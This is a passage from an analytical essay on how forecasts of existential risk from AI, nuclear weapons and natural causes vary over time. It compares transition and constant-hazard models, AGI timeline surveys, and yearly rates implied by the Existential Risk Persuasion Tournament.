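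Hubinger's estimate of a chance of over 10% within a decade is compatible with very different estimates for a century. If the same risk recurred every decade, 10% would become 65% over a century. If Hubinger instead thinks that the transition is nearly certain to come within the decade and that we will be safe afterwards, his estimate for the century would be hardly higher than his estimate for the decade.

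An estimate can easily combine a c for one event with an F for another. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites a 2014 survey in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. The experts gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years, and 75% within thirty. Given those answers, multiplying the danger of superintelligence by the chance of human-level AI by 2035 dates the catastrophe too early, perhaps by decades. Many forecasters now expect a much shorter gap, but the two dates are still separate forecasts.

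Uncertainty about the date also makes a transition risk look like a state risk. In the example, the forecaster expects danger only for a short time around the arrival, but the risk is spread over 74 years because they don't know when it will happen.

### If the danger continues afterwards

The model so far assumes that anyone who gets through the transition is safe. To drop that assumption, let b be the hazard rate in every year after a transition that humanity survives. If the transition comes in year t, the chance of a later catastrophe by T is 1 − exp(−b(T − t)), and the forecaster has to average this over all the possible dates. When b is small, the total is close to

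P(T) ≈ c × F(T) + (1 − c) × b × Y(T)

where Y(T) is the average number of years that will have passed since the transition by T, counting zero for futures in which it hasn't happened. If the invented forecaster spreads the chance of the transition evenly between the stated dates, Y is about 2 years by 2035, 12 by 2050 and 54 by 2100. Using the exact formula, the risk becomes:

| By the end of | No risk afterwards | 0.1% a year afterwards | 1% a year afterwards |
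|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 5% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| 2050 | 7.5% | 8.5% | 17% |
| 2100 | 9.5% | 14% | 46% |

The risk by 2035 depends mostly on c and F, so a forecaster can defend an estimate for that date with only a vague opinion about the world after the transition. An estimate for 2100 depends heavily on that opinion. Even a risk of 0.1% a year after the transition would add up to as much risk as the transition itself in about 105 years.

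### How forecasts of AGI dates change the risk

People revise F much more often than they revise c. Two groups that published dates in 2026 show how far apart forecasts can be.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth survey wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), conducted in April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that the panel does agree by then, the experts gave a 25% chance that it does so by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

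Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so F is each percentage multiplied by 0.8. The result is approximate because the figures are group medians. The last column uses a c of 10%, which is not the panel's figure.

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | F | Risk if c is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 2% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 4% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 6% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 8% |

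Multiplying by the 80% probability gives even odds of AGI only in the late 2050s. The institute's heading for this result, "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", is easy to misread as even odds by 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date three years earlier.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, expects the change much sooner and has moved its dates earlier all year. One of its milestones is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

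The large change came in November, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that another forecasting group, Sentinel, brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028.

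With a c of 10%, the 35–65% gives a risk of 3.5% to 6.5% by the end of 2027, and the LEAP experts' dates give 2% by 2039. The difference is small by 2100 because F can't exceed 100%. Even certainty that the transition will come would raise the LEAP-based figure only from 8% to 10%.

The forecast dates differ partly because the milestones differ. A system that one company runs in secret might meet Lifland and colleagues' milestone long before LEAP's panellists could agree that a cheap commercial product exists. Lifland and colleagues also assume no deliberate slowdown, so anyone who thinks governments may impose one would have reason to use a lower F.

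Earlier AGI dates therefore greatly affect risk estimates for the next decade but barely affect estimates for 2100, as long as c stays the same. Suppose someone who thought AGI was 80% likely by 2100 now expects it sooner and doubles their estimate of the risk by 2100. The earlier date can raise their original estimate by at most a quarter, so they must also have become more pessimistic about how the transition will end.

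### Whether the chance of catastrophe depends on the date

The risk from AI may be higher if the transition comes early, because there would be less time to learn how to control the technology. This is the argument for delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a July proposal by the AI Futures Project to slow AI research and put off superintelligence until 2040, so that the world is ready when it comes. The proposal makes sense only if superintelligence would be less risky in 2040 than it would be sooner.

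*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a rough guess that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research on alignment (making AI do what people intend) lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On those numbers, c is 45% for a transition in 2027, 32% in 2040 and 22% in 2050. Moving the transition from 2050 to 2027 would then roughly double the by-2100 risk, even if the transition was certain to happen by 2100 in either case.

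Delay adds some risk, because state risks from other sources keep accumulating. The same paper takes its figures for these risks from Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 per century from nuclear war and about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together. Waiting from 2027 to 2040 therefore adds about 0.013 percentage points of risk from nuclear war and 0.0013 from natural causes, while c falls by 13 points, a reduction nearly a thousand times larger than the added risk. Delay would stop being the safer choice only if other dangers added about one percentage point a year. According to the paper, the best argument for haste is that new technologies such as synthetic biology could give many people the means of mass killing.

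These numbers are weak evidence, and the paper calls them very uncertain. The one-point-a-year decline is the least reliable of them. Research may get harder once people have solved the easy problems, or it may become more useful as the systems under study come to resemble the dangerous ones, in which case a year of delay just before the transition is worth more than a year of delay now. But the result of the comparison would hold even if the numbers were off by quite a lot. If alignment research lowered c by only a tenth of a point a year, a year of delay would still reduce risk by much more than the state risks would add in that year on Ord's figures.

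Bostrom also judged the state risk of the world before AI to be low compared with the risk of the transition. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his book, records an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect around 10^22 stars and have found no sign of any civilization that spread among them, so some step between a lifeless planet and a visible civilization must be extremely hard. If that step still lies ahead of humanity, runaway AI is a poor candidate for it, since an AI that took over its planet and expanded would be just as visible. The danger would more likely come from something before AI, and waiting in the present state would be riskier than Bostrom thinks. But the hard step may equally be behind us, for instance in the origin of life. One member of the reading group concluded that it is, because the known dangers don't look nearly deadly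 enough to stop almost every civilization.

### Nuclear weapons and the argument over lasting safety

Nuclear weapons fit the transition model poorly. Their invention was a single event with a date, and in 1940 someone could sensibly have asked how likely it was to happen and how likely it was to end in disaster. Humanity survived it, but most of the danger came later, from arsenals that still exist 81 years on. If AI follows the same pattern, the first superintelligence will begin a long period of risk.

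The model can account for this with a larger b. The usual argument that b should be close to zero for AI, even though it wasn't for nuclear weapons, is that a superintelligence under good control might protect people against the next dangerous invention, which nuclear weapons can't do. That seems most plausible if one such system, or a few cooperating ones, can prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. If dozens of rival governments and companies each control a superintelligence, the situation looks much more like that with nuclear weapons. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that aligned superintelligence will solve some, but not all, of the problems that rapid AI progress creates.

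A dispute about much longer periods depends on the same question. Bostrom imagined a future in which Earth has a billion people at any one time for a billion years, which comes to about 10^16 lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save a hundred million lives on average. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this reduction, though it sounds tiny, applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk is the same in every century, even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving them all requires a risk of less than two in a million per century. For someone who puts the current risk at 10% per century, that means reducing it by a factor of more than 50,000.

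Commenters replied that he had assumed the risk is the same in every century, which was what they doubted. One proposed treating the future as two stages. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the rest of the billion years. Raising the first chance from 1% to 1.01% would then raise the overall chance of survival by one in a hundred million. That seems a modest change, though the same reduction in cumulative risk looked practically impossible at a constant rate.

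Thorstad partly agreed, suggesting that a constant rate is a reasonable average when risk varies little between centuries and a bad one when it varies a lot. But he wanted reasons to expect the risk to fall, since a fall needs explaining if technology causes the danger and keeps advancing quickly. He also complained that people often assign a probability to a model without giving an argument for it.

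Both sides' arithmetic is sound, and they disagree about whether b can become almost exactly zero. Surviving for a billion years would require that, but over the 74 years to 2100 b can be much higher. A b of 0.01% a year would make survival over a billion years extremely unlikely, yet it would add only half a percentage point to the invented forecaster's 9.5%. Thorstad's challenge therefore weakens claims about the distant future far more than it weakens the transition model as a way of comparing risks this century.

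### Why the risk might rise and then fall

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) offers one worked-out answer to Thorstad's question. It begins with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The chance of surviving forever is exp(−X), where X is the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time. If the rate never falls below some positive level, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Humanity can survive forever only if the rate eventually falls towards zero quickly enough to keep X finite.

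Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason why the hazard rate might rise with technology at first and then decline. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and the future they could lose more. At some point a sensible government starts giving up consumption for safety, for example by banning dangerous processes, and it gives up more as wealth grows. They call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea in economics that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop.

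The argument holds only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as consumption grows. Otherwise, the model's planner never spends enough on safety, and catastrophe is eventually certain. In a simulation meant to start around 1949, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall around 2049. Humanity's chance of long-term survival from today is then about 65%. The 0.1% is again the Stern Review's assumption, so the 65% is only an illustration.

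In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead in technology raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. Faster progress helps because the danger here is a state risk, which builds up with the time spent at each dangerous level.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider their own version of transition risk, in which the hazard rate depends on how fast technology advances. If the rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ. It also halves the time needed for any given amount of progress, so the total risk over that progress is multiplied by about 2^(ζ − 1).

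| ζ | Effect of doubling the speed on the risk from a given stretch of progress |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | halves it |
| 0.5 | cuts it by about 30% |
| 1 | leaves it unchanged |
| 2 | doubles it |

A ζ of 1 corresponds to a constant c in the c × F(T) model, so an earlier transition brings the risk sooner without changing its size. A ζ above 1 corresponds to a c that rises when people rush. For transition risk without any safety policy, whether speed is good or bad therefore depends on ζ, which nobody has measured.

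Acceleration looks safer when the model includes a government that responds sensibly. Once such a government is already spending on safety, a brief acceleration raises the total risk only if ζ exceeds a higher threshold, which is 5 with the values used in the simulation. But this result depends on the assumption that one safety effort can cover many experiments at once. That is realistic for testing wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

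Their general case for speed also assumes that all technology accelerates together and that policy is close to ideal. In one of their examples, speeding up the dangerous technologies while safety measures improve at their old pace lowers the chance of survival to zero. A race between AI companies looks more like that example than like balanced growth, so their result only weakly supports building superintelligence sooner. It better supports the idea that b could fall over time, although in their simulation b falls over many decades, unlike the sudden drop in risk that a well-controlled superintelligence might bring.

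### More than one transition

AI risk may also come in several steps. *Superintelligence 27* describes a future in which people learn to copy human brains into computers before they build other kinds of superintelligent AI. This first transition might be safer than going straight to AI, but a second one would still follow. Bostrom thought the second might be less explosive because the copied minds would already be fast and numerous, but he was unsure whether the total risk would be lower.

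If two transitions are certain to happen and carry risks of catastrophe c₁ and c₂, the total risk is 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂). Two transitions with a 10% risk each give a total of 19%. Ten with a 1% risk each give 9.6%, and if they come at regular intervals through the century, the risk over time is almost indistinguishable from a constant hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a similar model by the economist Charles Jones, in which each new technology is a round of Russian roulette.

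The transition model therefore applies only if most of the danger comes from one step, or from a few steps close together. If AI improves through a long series of systems, each slightly riskier to release than the last, a constant or slowly rising rate describes the danger better than a jump. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, as Lifland and colleagues expect, many of those steps could fall within a year or two, which would look like a single step on the scale of a century.

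### Effects on other dangers

The assumption of a constant hazard rate can fail even for nuclear war if AI changes the conditions under which states keep the peace. A danger that now runs at 0.1% a year comes to about 7% over the 74 years to 2100 if the rate stays constant. With an AI transition on the invented forecaster's dates, and leaving aside catastrophes from AI itself, the total falls to about 2% if the transition goes well and ends the danger completely, or rises to about 17% if the transition triples the annual rate.

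AI could reduce or increase other existential risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* predicts that an aligned superintelligence would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, with new technology or by settling other planets. Ord told Fitch that mass unemployment caused by AI could strain relations between countries and tempt desperate governments into radical policies. He also guessed that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. An AI race that made such a war more likely would therefore increase risks that tables of estimates list under other headings.

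Anyone who compares a century of AI risk with a century of nuclear risk has to decide what to assume about AI in the nuclear figure. Most published nuclear figures are probably based on something like the present world, which is reasonable for the next few years but less so for 2090.

### Harm that accumulates

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that an AI catastrophe might not happen around the arrival of a particular AI system, as the discussion so far has assumed. On the usual view, which the paper calls decisive, an extremely powerful AI causes an abrupt disaster. On the accumulative view, many smaller harms from AI build up and weaken society until an ordinary shock causes a collapse from which it never recovers. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gases, where no single emission matters much, and with the gradual growth of nuclear arsenals.

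The paper illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories design pathogens with AI's help, and surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to fix.

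In this story there may be no superintelligence and no date on which the transition occurs, so F(T) has nothing to refer to. A constant hazard rate doesn't fit either, because the danger grows as society weakens. Kasirzadeh gives no equation, but a simple stand-in is a hazard rate that starts at zero and rises in proportion to time. If it too reaches 9.5% by 2100, the three patterns compare as follows:

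| By the end of | Transition | Constant rate | Steadily rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.15% |
| 2050 | 7.5% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 2100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Defenders of the decisive view can reply that Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a decisive event, and that even in Kasirzadeh's story the collapse itself is sudden. Both points are true, but neither shows that the timing of the collapse follows the timing of AGI, as the c × F(T) model requires. Someone who believes in both dangers can also add them together, and would then expect a jump in risk around the transition on top of a slow rise. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows that the slow rise is conceivable but not how likely it is.

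The highest of the three figures for risk by 2035 is more than thirty times the lowest, although all three come from the same by-2100 estimate. Readers can't tell from a single published number which pattern its author had in mind, but they often can if the same person also gave a number for an earlier date.

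## What forecasts for several dates imply about yearly risk

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) estimated the chance of each disaster by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. Comparing the three estimates shows roughly how much risk they expected in each period. They expected the yearly risk of a nuclear catastrophe to stay nearly level, and the yearly risk from AI to start very low and climb steeply after 2030.

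### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and existential risk in general. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described its four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. The organizers then merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, but few changed their minds.

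The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Hadshar explains that for later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored higher the closer they came. Forecasters therefore had different incentives for their by-2030 forecasts than for their later ones. An accuracy prize also can't reward a correct forecast of extinction, because no one would be alive to receive it.

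For the AI extinction question, forecasters estimated the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each date. The catastrophe questions concerned the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For nuclear risk, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote "incidents involving nuclear weapons" instead of "nuclear war" to include terrorist attacks and avoid having to define war. Dirty bombs and accidents at power stations did not count.

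| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
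| Nuclear extinction, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear extinction, nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Natural extinction, superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |

The 4.75% for AI extinction that Shendruk charts came from specialists in existential risk generally. The AI specialists gave 3%.

### The yearly rates

The superforecasters' nuclear forecasts leave a 99.5% chance of reaching the end of 2030 without a catastrophe and a 98.17% chance of reaching the end of 2050. Dividing 98.17% by 99.5% gives 98.66%, the chance of getting through 2031–2050 if nothing has happened before. The twentieth root of that is 99.933%, so the average hazard rate over those twenty years is 0.067% a year. In general, if S₁ and S₂ are the survival probabilities at the start and end of a period of n years, the average rate is

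h = 1 − (S₂/S₁)^(1/n)

If the first period begins at the start of 2023, the three periods last 8, 20 and 50 years. Simple subtraction and division give almost the same answer. For example, 1.83% minus 0.5%, divided by 20 years, is also 0.067% a year.

| Average rate per year | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
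| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.0013% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.063% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, nuclear experts | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.098% |
| Nuclear extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0013% |
| Nuclear extinction, nuclear experts | 0.0025% | 0.0050% | 0.0086% |
| Natural extinction, superforecasters | 0.00005% | 0.00005% | 0.00006% |

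A constant rate describes the nuclear catastrophe forecasts of both groups fairly well. The slight decline in yearly risk fits one team's report that some members wanted to spread the risk evenly over time, while others thought the period before the end of 2024 was unusually dangerous. The decline is clearer for a smaller event, the use of a nuclear weapon that kills more than 1,000 people. Superforecasters gave this event a 1.5% chance by the end of 2024 and a 4% chance by the end of 2030, or about 0.75% a year for two years and 0.43% a year afterwards.

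The AI extinction rates look very different. The superforecasters' rate is about 120 times as high in 2031–2050 as before 2031, then rises nearly fivefold after 2050. The experts' rate rises about twentyfold in 2031–2050, then falls by more than a quarter after 2050.

The superforecasters' yearly rate for extinction rises over time for both AI and nuclear weapons, about tenfold for nuclear weapons. Comparing their forecasts for nuclear catastrophe with those for AI extinction therefore doesn't show that nuclear risk has a constant rate and AI risk doesn't. Taken literally, the nuclear forecasts imply that a catastrophe after 2050 would be about fifteen times as likely to end in extinction as one before 2031. Superforecasters expected more warheads and more nuclear-armed countries than the experts did, which might explain part of this increase, but probably not all of it. They may have been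 unsure how to distinguish one very small probability from another.

Their forecasts for extinction from asteroids and other natural dangers, by contrast, imply a steady risk of about one in two million a year, well within the bounds that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's long survival. For these dangers, they could start from a known yearly rate and multiply it by the number of years. They had no such rate for nuclear extinction, and even less to go on for AI.

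### When the forecasters expected advanced AI

The two groups' extinction rates from AI peak at different times partly because the groups expected advanced AI at different times. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the median date for an advanced AI system, which the institute defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046 among the AI experts and 2060 among the superforecasters. Each group's rate is highest in the period that contains its median date.

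The forecasts still don't fit the simplest transition model, in which all the danger comes at the moment of transition and the chance of disaster is the same whenever that happens. Under that model, the experts would have put at least half of their by-2100 risk before 2050, because they thought the transition more likely than not by then, but they put only 37% there. The superforecasters put only 8% of theirs before 2050, which is hard to reconcile with even odds of advanced AI by 2060. Both groups seem to have expected either a delay between the arrival of advanced AI and any extinction it causes, or AI that grows more dangerous for decades. The delay looks shorter for catastrophes that leave survivors, for which superforecasters put 34% of the by-2100 risk before 2050 and experts put 42%.

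A later study by the institute found an even larger disagreement about timing. It brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The institute then asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including the loss of half the world's population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The worried group's estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

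At a constant yearly risk, the sceptics' 0.1% by 2100 would become just over 1% in a thousand years. The wider outcomes explain some of the gap between 1% and 30%, but probably not all of it. Extending the sceptics' rate for this century would badly misstate what they believe about the next ten centuries.

### Problems with the implied rates

The rates come from medians of separate questions, and a different person may be the median forecaster for each date. These three invented forecasters show what can go wrong:

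| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly rate after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Forecaster B | 0% | 1% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Forecaster C | 1% | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Median of each date | 1% | 2% | 4% | 0.04% |

Two of the three expect no danger after 2050, so the median of the three yearly rates for that period is zero. The median forecasts for each date imply a rate of 0.04% a year, which none of the three believes. It would be better to calculate each person's yearly rates first and then take the median.

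In the institute's parallel survey of 478 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of nuclear extinction was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Many people probably wrote 1% for anything that seemed very unlikely. If the medians were one person's forecast, they would imply serious danger until 2030, no danger for the next twenty years, and then danger again.

The tournament's own smallest numbers may have a similar problem. The 120-fold rise depends on the superforecasters' median of 0.0001%, or one in a million, by 2030. If their median had been 0.001%, which may feel much the same to someone typing it in, the rise would have been twelvefold. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a passage reporting that the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked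 for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had views. That seems right, but even a much weaker effect could change the 2030 figure tenfold.

The experts' peak is fragile for a different reason. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, and if their median for 2050 had been 0.88% instead of 1.1%, the rates before and after 2050 would have been equal. The superforecasters' continued rise is less fragile, since their 2050 median would have to be more than three times as high to eliminate it.

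The people who were best at predicting others' answers gave much lower estimates than the full groups, but their risk followed the same pattern over time, which gives some support to both shapes. Hadshar reports separate medians for the top fifth of each group on reciprocal scoring. The 16 superforecasters gave AI extinction 0.0001%, 0.002% and 0.088%, so their yearly risk keeps rising. The five experts gave 0.0003%, 0.08% and 0.24%, so their yearly risk again peaks between 2031 and 2050, at about 0.004%.

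Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for steep curves. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them, as with a forecast for 2100 rather than 2030. This could inflate the later part of the worried experts' curve. It doesn't explain why the superforecasters, who were less worried, had the steepest curve. The same participants' forecasts of nuclear catastrophe also didn't become more extreme at longer ranges.

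The forecasts are also four years old, and the AI ones have proved the least accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checks forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

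On another question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, so we would expect both groups to forecast very low extinction rates before 2031. Expecting AGI sooner is a reason to move some of the later risk to earlier years. In the institute's 2026 panel, which used a different definition of AGI, superforecasters gave a median arrival date of 2047 if AGI arrives this century. Dates like that would raise the superforecasters' rate for 2031–2050 and bring their curve closer to the experts'.

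None of this shows which group to believe. Superforecasters did worse on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their views of long-range risk.

### Spreading the risk evenly, or letting it jump

Two analysts have converted XPT forecasts into yearly rates, using opposite assumptions. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) measures how far the participants disagreed. It uses the constant-hazard conversion to spread each participant's forecast for 2100 evenly over the 78 years from the start of 2023. For AI extinction, the median among superforecasters and experts together was 0.0129% a year, or about 1% by 2100. The 95th percentile was 0.593% a year, 489,000 times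 the 5th percentile of about one in 83 million. Seven of the 163 participants, six of them superforecasters, gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero. Grilo excluded these forecasts as unreasonable, supposing that the participants meant an astronomically small chance.

For this purpose the even spread does little harm. The conversion leaves the order of the forecasters unchanged, so the median forecaster stays the same person, and the gap between optimists and pessimists is enormous on any assumption. The trouble starts when someone uses the yearly rate for a particular year. Working backwards from the group medians for 2100 shows how badly it can fail:

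| | Even yearly rate | Implied risk by 2030 | Actual forecast | Implied risk by 2050 | Actual forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.052% | 0.42% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.83% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0049% | 0.039% | 0.0001% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.039% | 0.31% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

For nuclear catastrophe, spreading the risk evenly over the years gives results that differ by about a fifth from the forecasters' own answers for earlier dates. For AI extinction by 2030, the same method gives about 16 times the experts' answer and nearly 400 times the superforecasters'. It matches the experts' 2050 figure only because a low yearly risk before 2031 and a high one afterwards happen to average out.

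Clancy (2024) needed a yearly risk that changes over time, because *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* examines whether faster science does more harm than good if it brings forward the day when small groups can build new viruses. Spreading the risk evenly across years would have ruled out such a day by assumption.

The biosecurity experts put the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity at 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. Clancy raised these to 1.26%, 9.06% and 14.62%, to give the chance of such a pandemic if neither extinction from another cause nor an AI-driven economic transformation comes first. The method then assumes a low yearly rate q₀ until some year t, and a higher rate q₁ from then on:

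(1 − q₀)^(t − 2023) × (1 − q₁)^(2050 − t) = 1 − 0.0906

The forecast for 2030 gives a q₀ of 0.18%. (Clancy counts seven years to 2030. Counting eight, to the end of that year, lowers q₀ to 0.16%.) That leaves one equation with two unknowns, q₁ and the date of the jump, so the forecasts can't determine the date. q₁ is 0.41% a year if the dangerous period begins in 2030, 0.53% if it begins in 2037, and 1.1% if it begins in 2045. Clancy chose 2037, aiming for the highest rate that doesn't depend too heavily on the exact year. For superforecasters, the same method gives a rise from 0.04% to 0.08% in 2038.

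Clancy's model keeps the risk at 0.53% a year after 2050, although the experts' forecast for 2100 implies that it falls to 0.13%. At the higher rate, the total by 2100 would be about 30%, twice what the experts said. Clancy accepts this because it counts against science, and so makes the report's finding in favour of science harder to reach. For the 2080s, then, the 0.53% is a cautious assumption rather than a forecast.

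The jump also doesn't match everyone's forecasts. Clancy tried a pessimistic set, read off charts near the experts' 90th percentile, and got a yearly risk of about 0.75% until 2030, 0.34% from then until 2050 and 0.64% afterwards. Probably few people expect a dip like that, and it may appear because different experts were the pessimists for different dates.

Clancy assumes no extinction risk before the jump. If the jump comes at the start of 2038, the AI experts' forecast of 3% by 2100 implies a risk of 0.048% a year afterwards. Spreading the 3% evenly gives 0.039% a year throughout. The two rates differ by only about a quarter after the jump, so the main disagreement is over the earlier years. Clancy's assumption gives a 0.63% risk by 2050, only a little over half the experts' forecast for that date. The even spread matches their forecast for 2050 but is far too high for 2030. Since forecasts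 are available for all three dates, there is little reason to use either method for AI.

### A question with no end date

Most surveys give only one date, and some give none. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked one group for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and gave no end date. The median answer was 5%. It asked another group the same question with "within the next 100 years" added, and the median was also 5%.

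One reading is that the researchers expect nearly all of the risk to fall within a century. The same survey's combined forecast supports this, giving even odds that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A researcher who puts the total risk at 5% and thinks 90% of it falls in the next hundred years should give a dated answer of 4.5%, which most people would round to 5%. The mean fell slightly, from 16.2% to 14.4%, though a difference of that size could be chance.

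Respondents may instead have had a general sense of how worrying AI is, written down a number to match, and ignored the time period. A third version of the question supports this reading. It covered only catastrophes caused by human inability to control advanced AI, which are a subset of those in the undated question, so the median should have been 5% or less, but it was 10%. If a change of wording can double the answer when it should stay the same or fall, two equal medians are weak evidence that respondents considered the time period.

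The researchers could hardly have assumed a constant hazard rate, since their undated answer would then have been close to 100%. A danger concentrated around one transition would explain the matching medians without assuming that respondents carelessly ignored the period, and the 2047 date makes it plausible that many saw the risk that way. Under either reading, the 5% can't be divided by 100 to get a yearly risk of 0.05%, because respondents who had a transition in mind see the risk as far from even, and those who ignored the period never gave a figure for a century. Asking a random group about the next ten years would help separate the two readings. Those who expect the transition around 2047 should give much less than 5%, while those who ignore the period would give 5% again.

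## How the number of deaths required changes the ranking

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by then. The same people answered both questions, which had the same deadline but required different numbers of deaths, so the time horizon can't explain the change in ranking.

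### The thresholds in use

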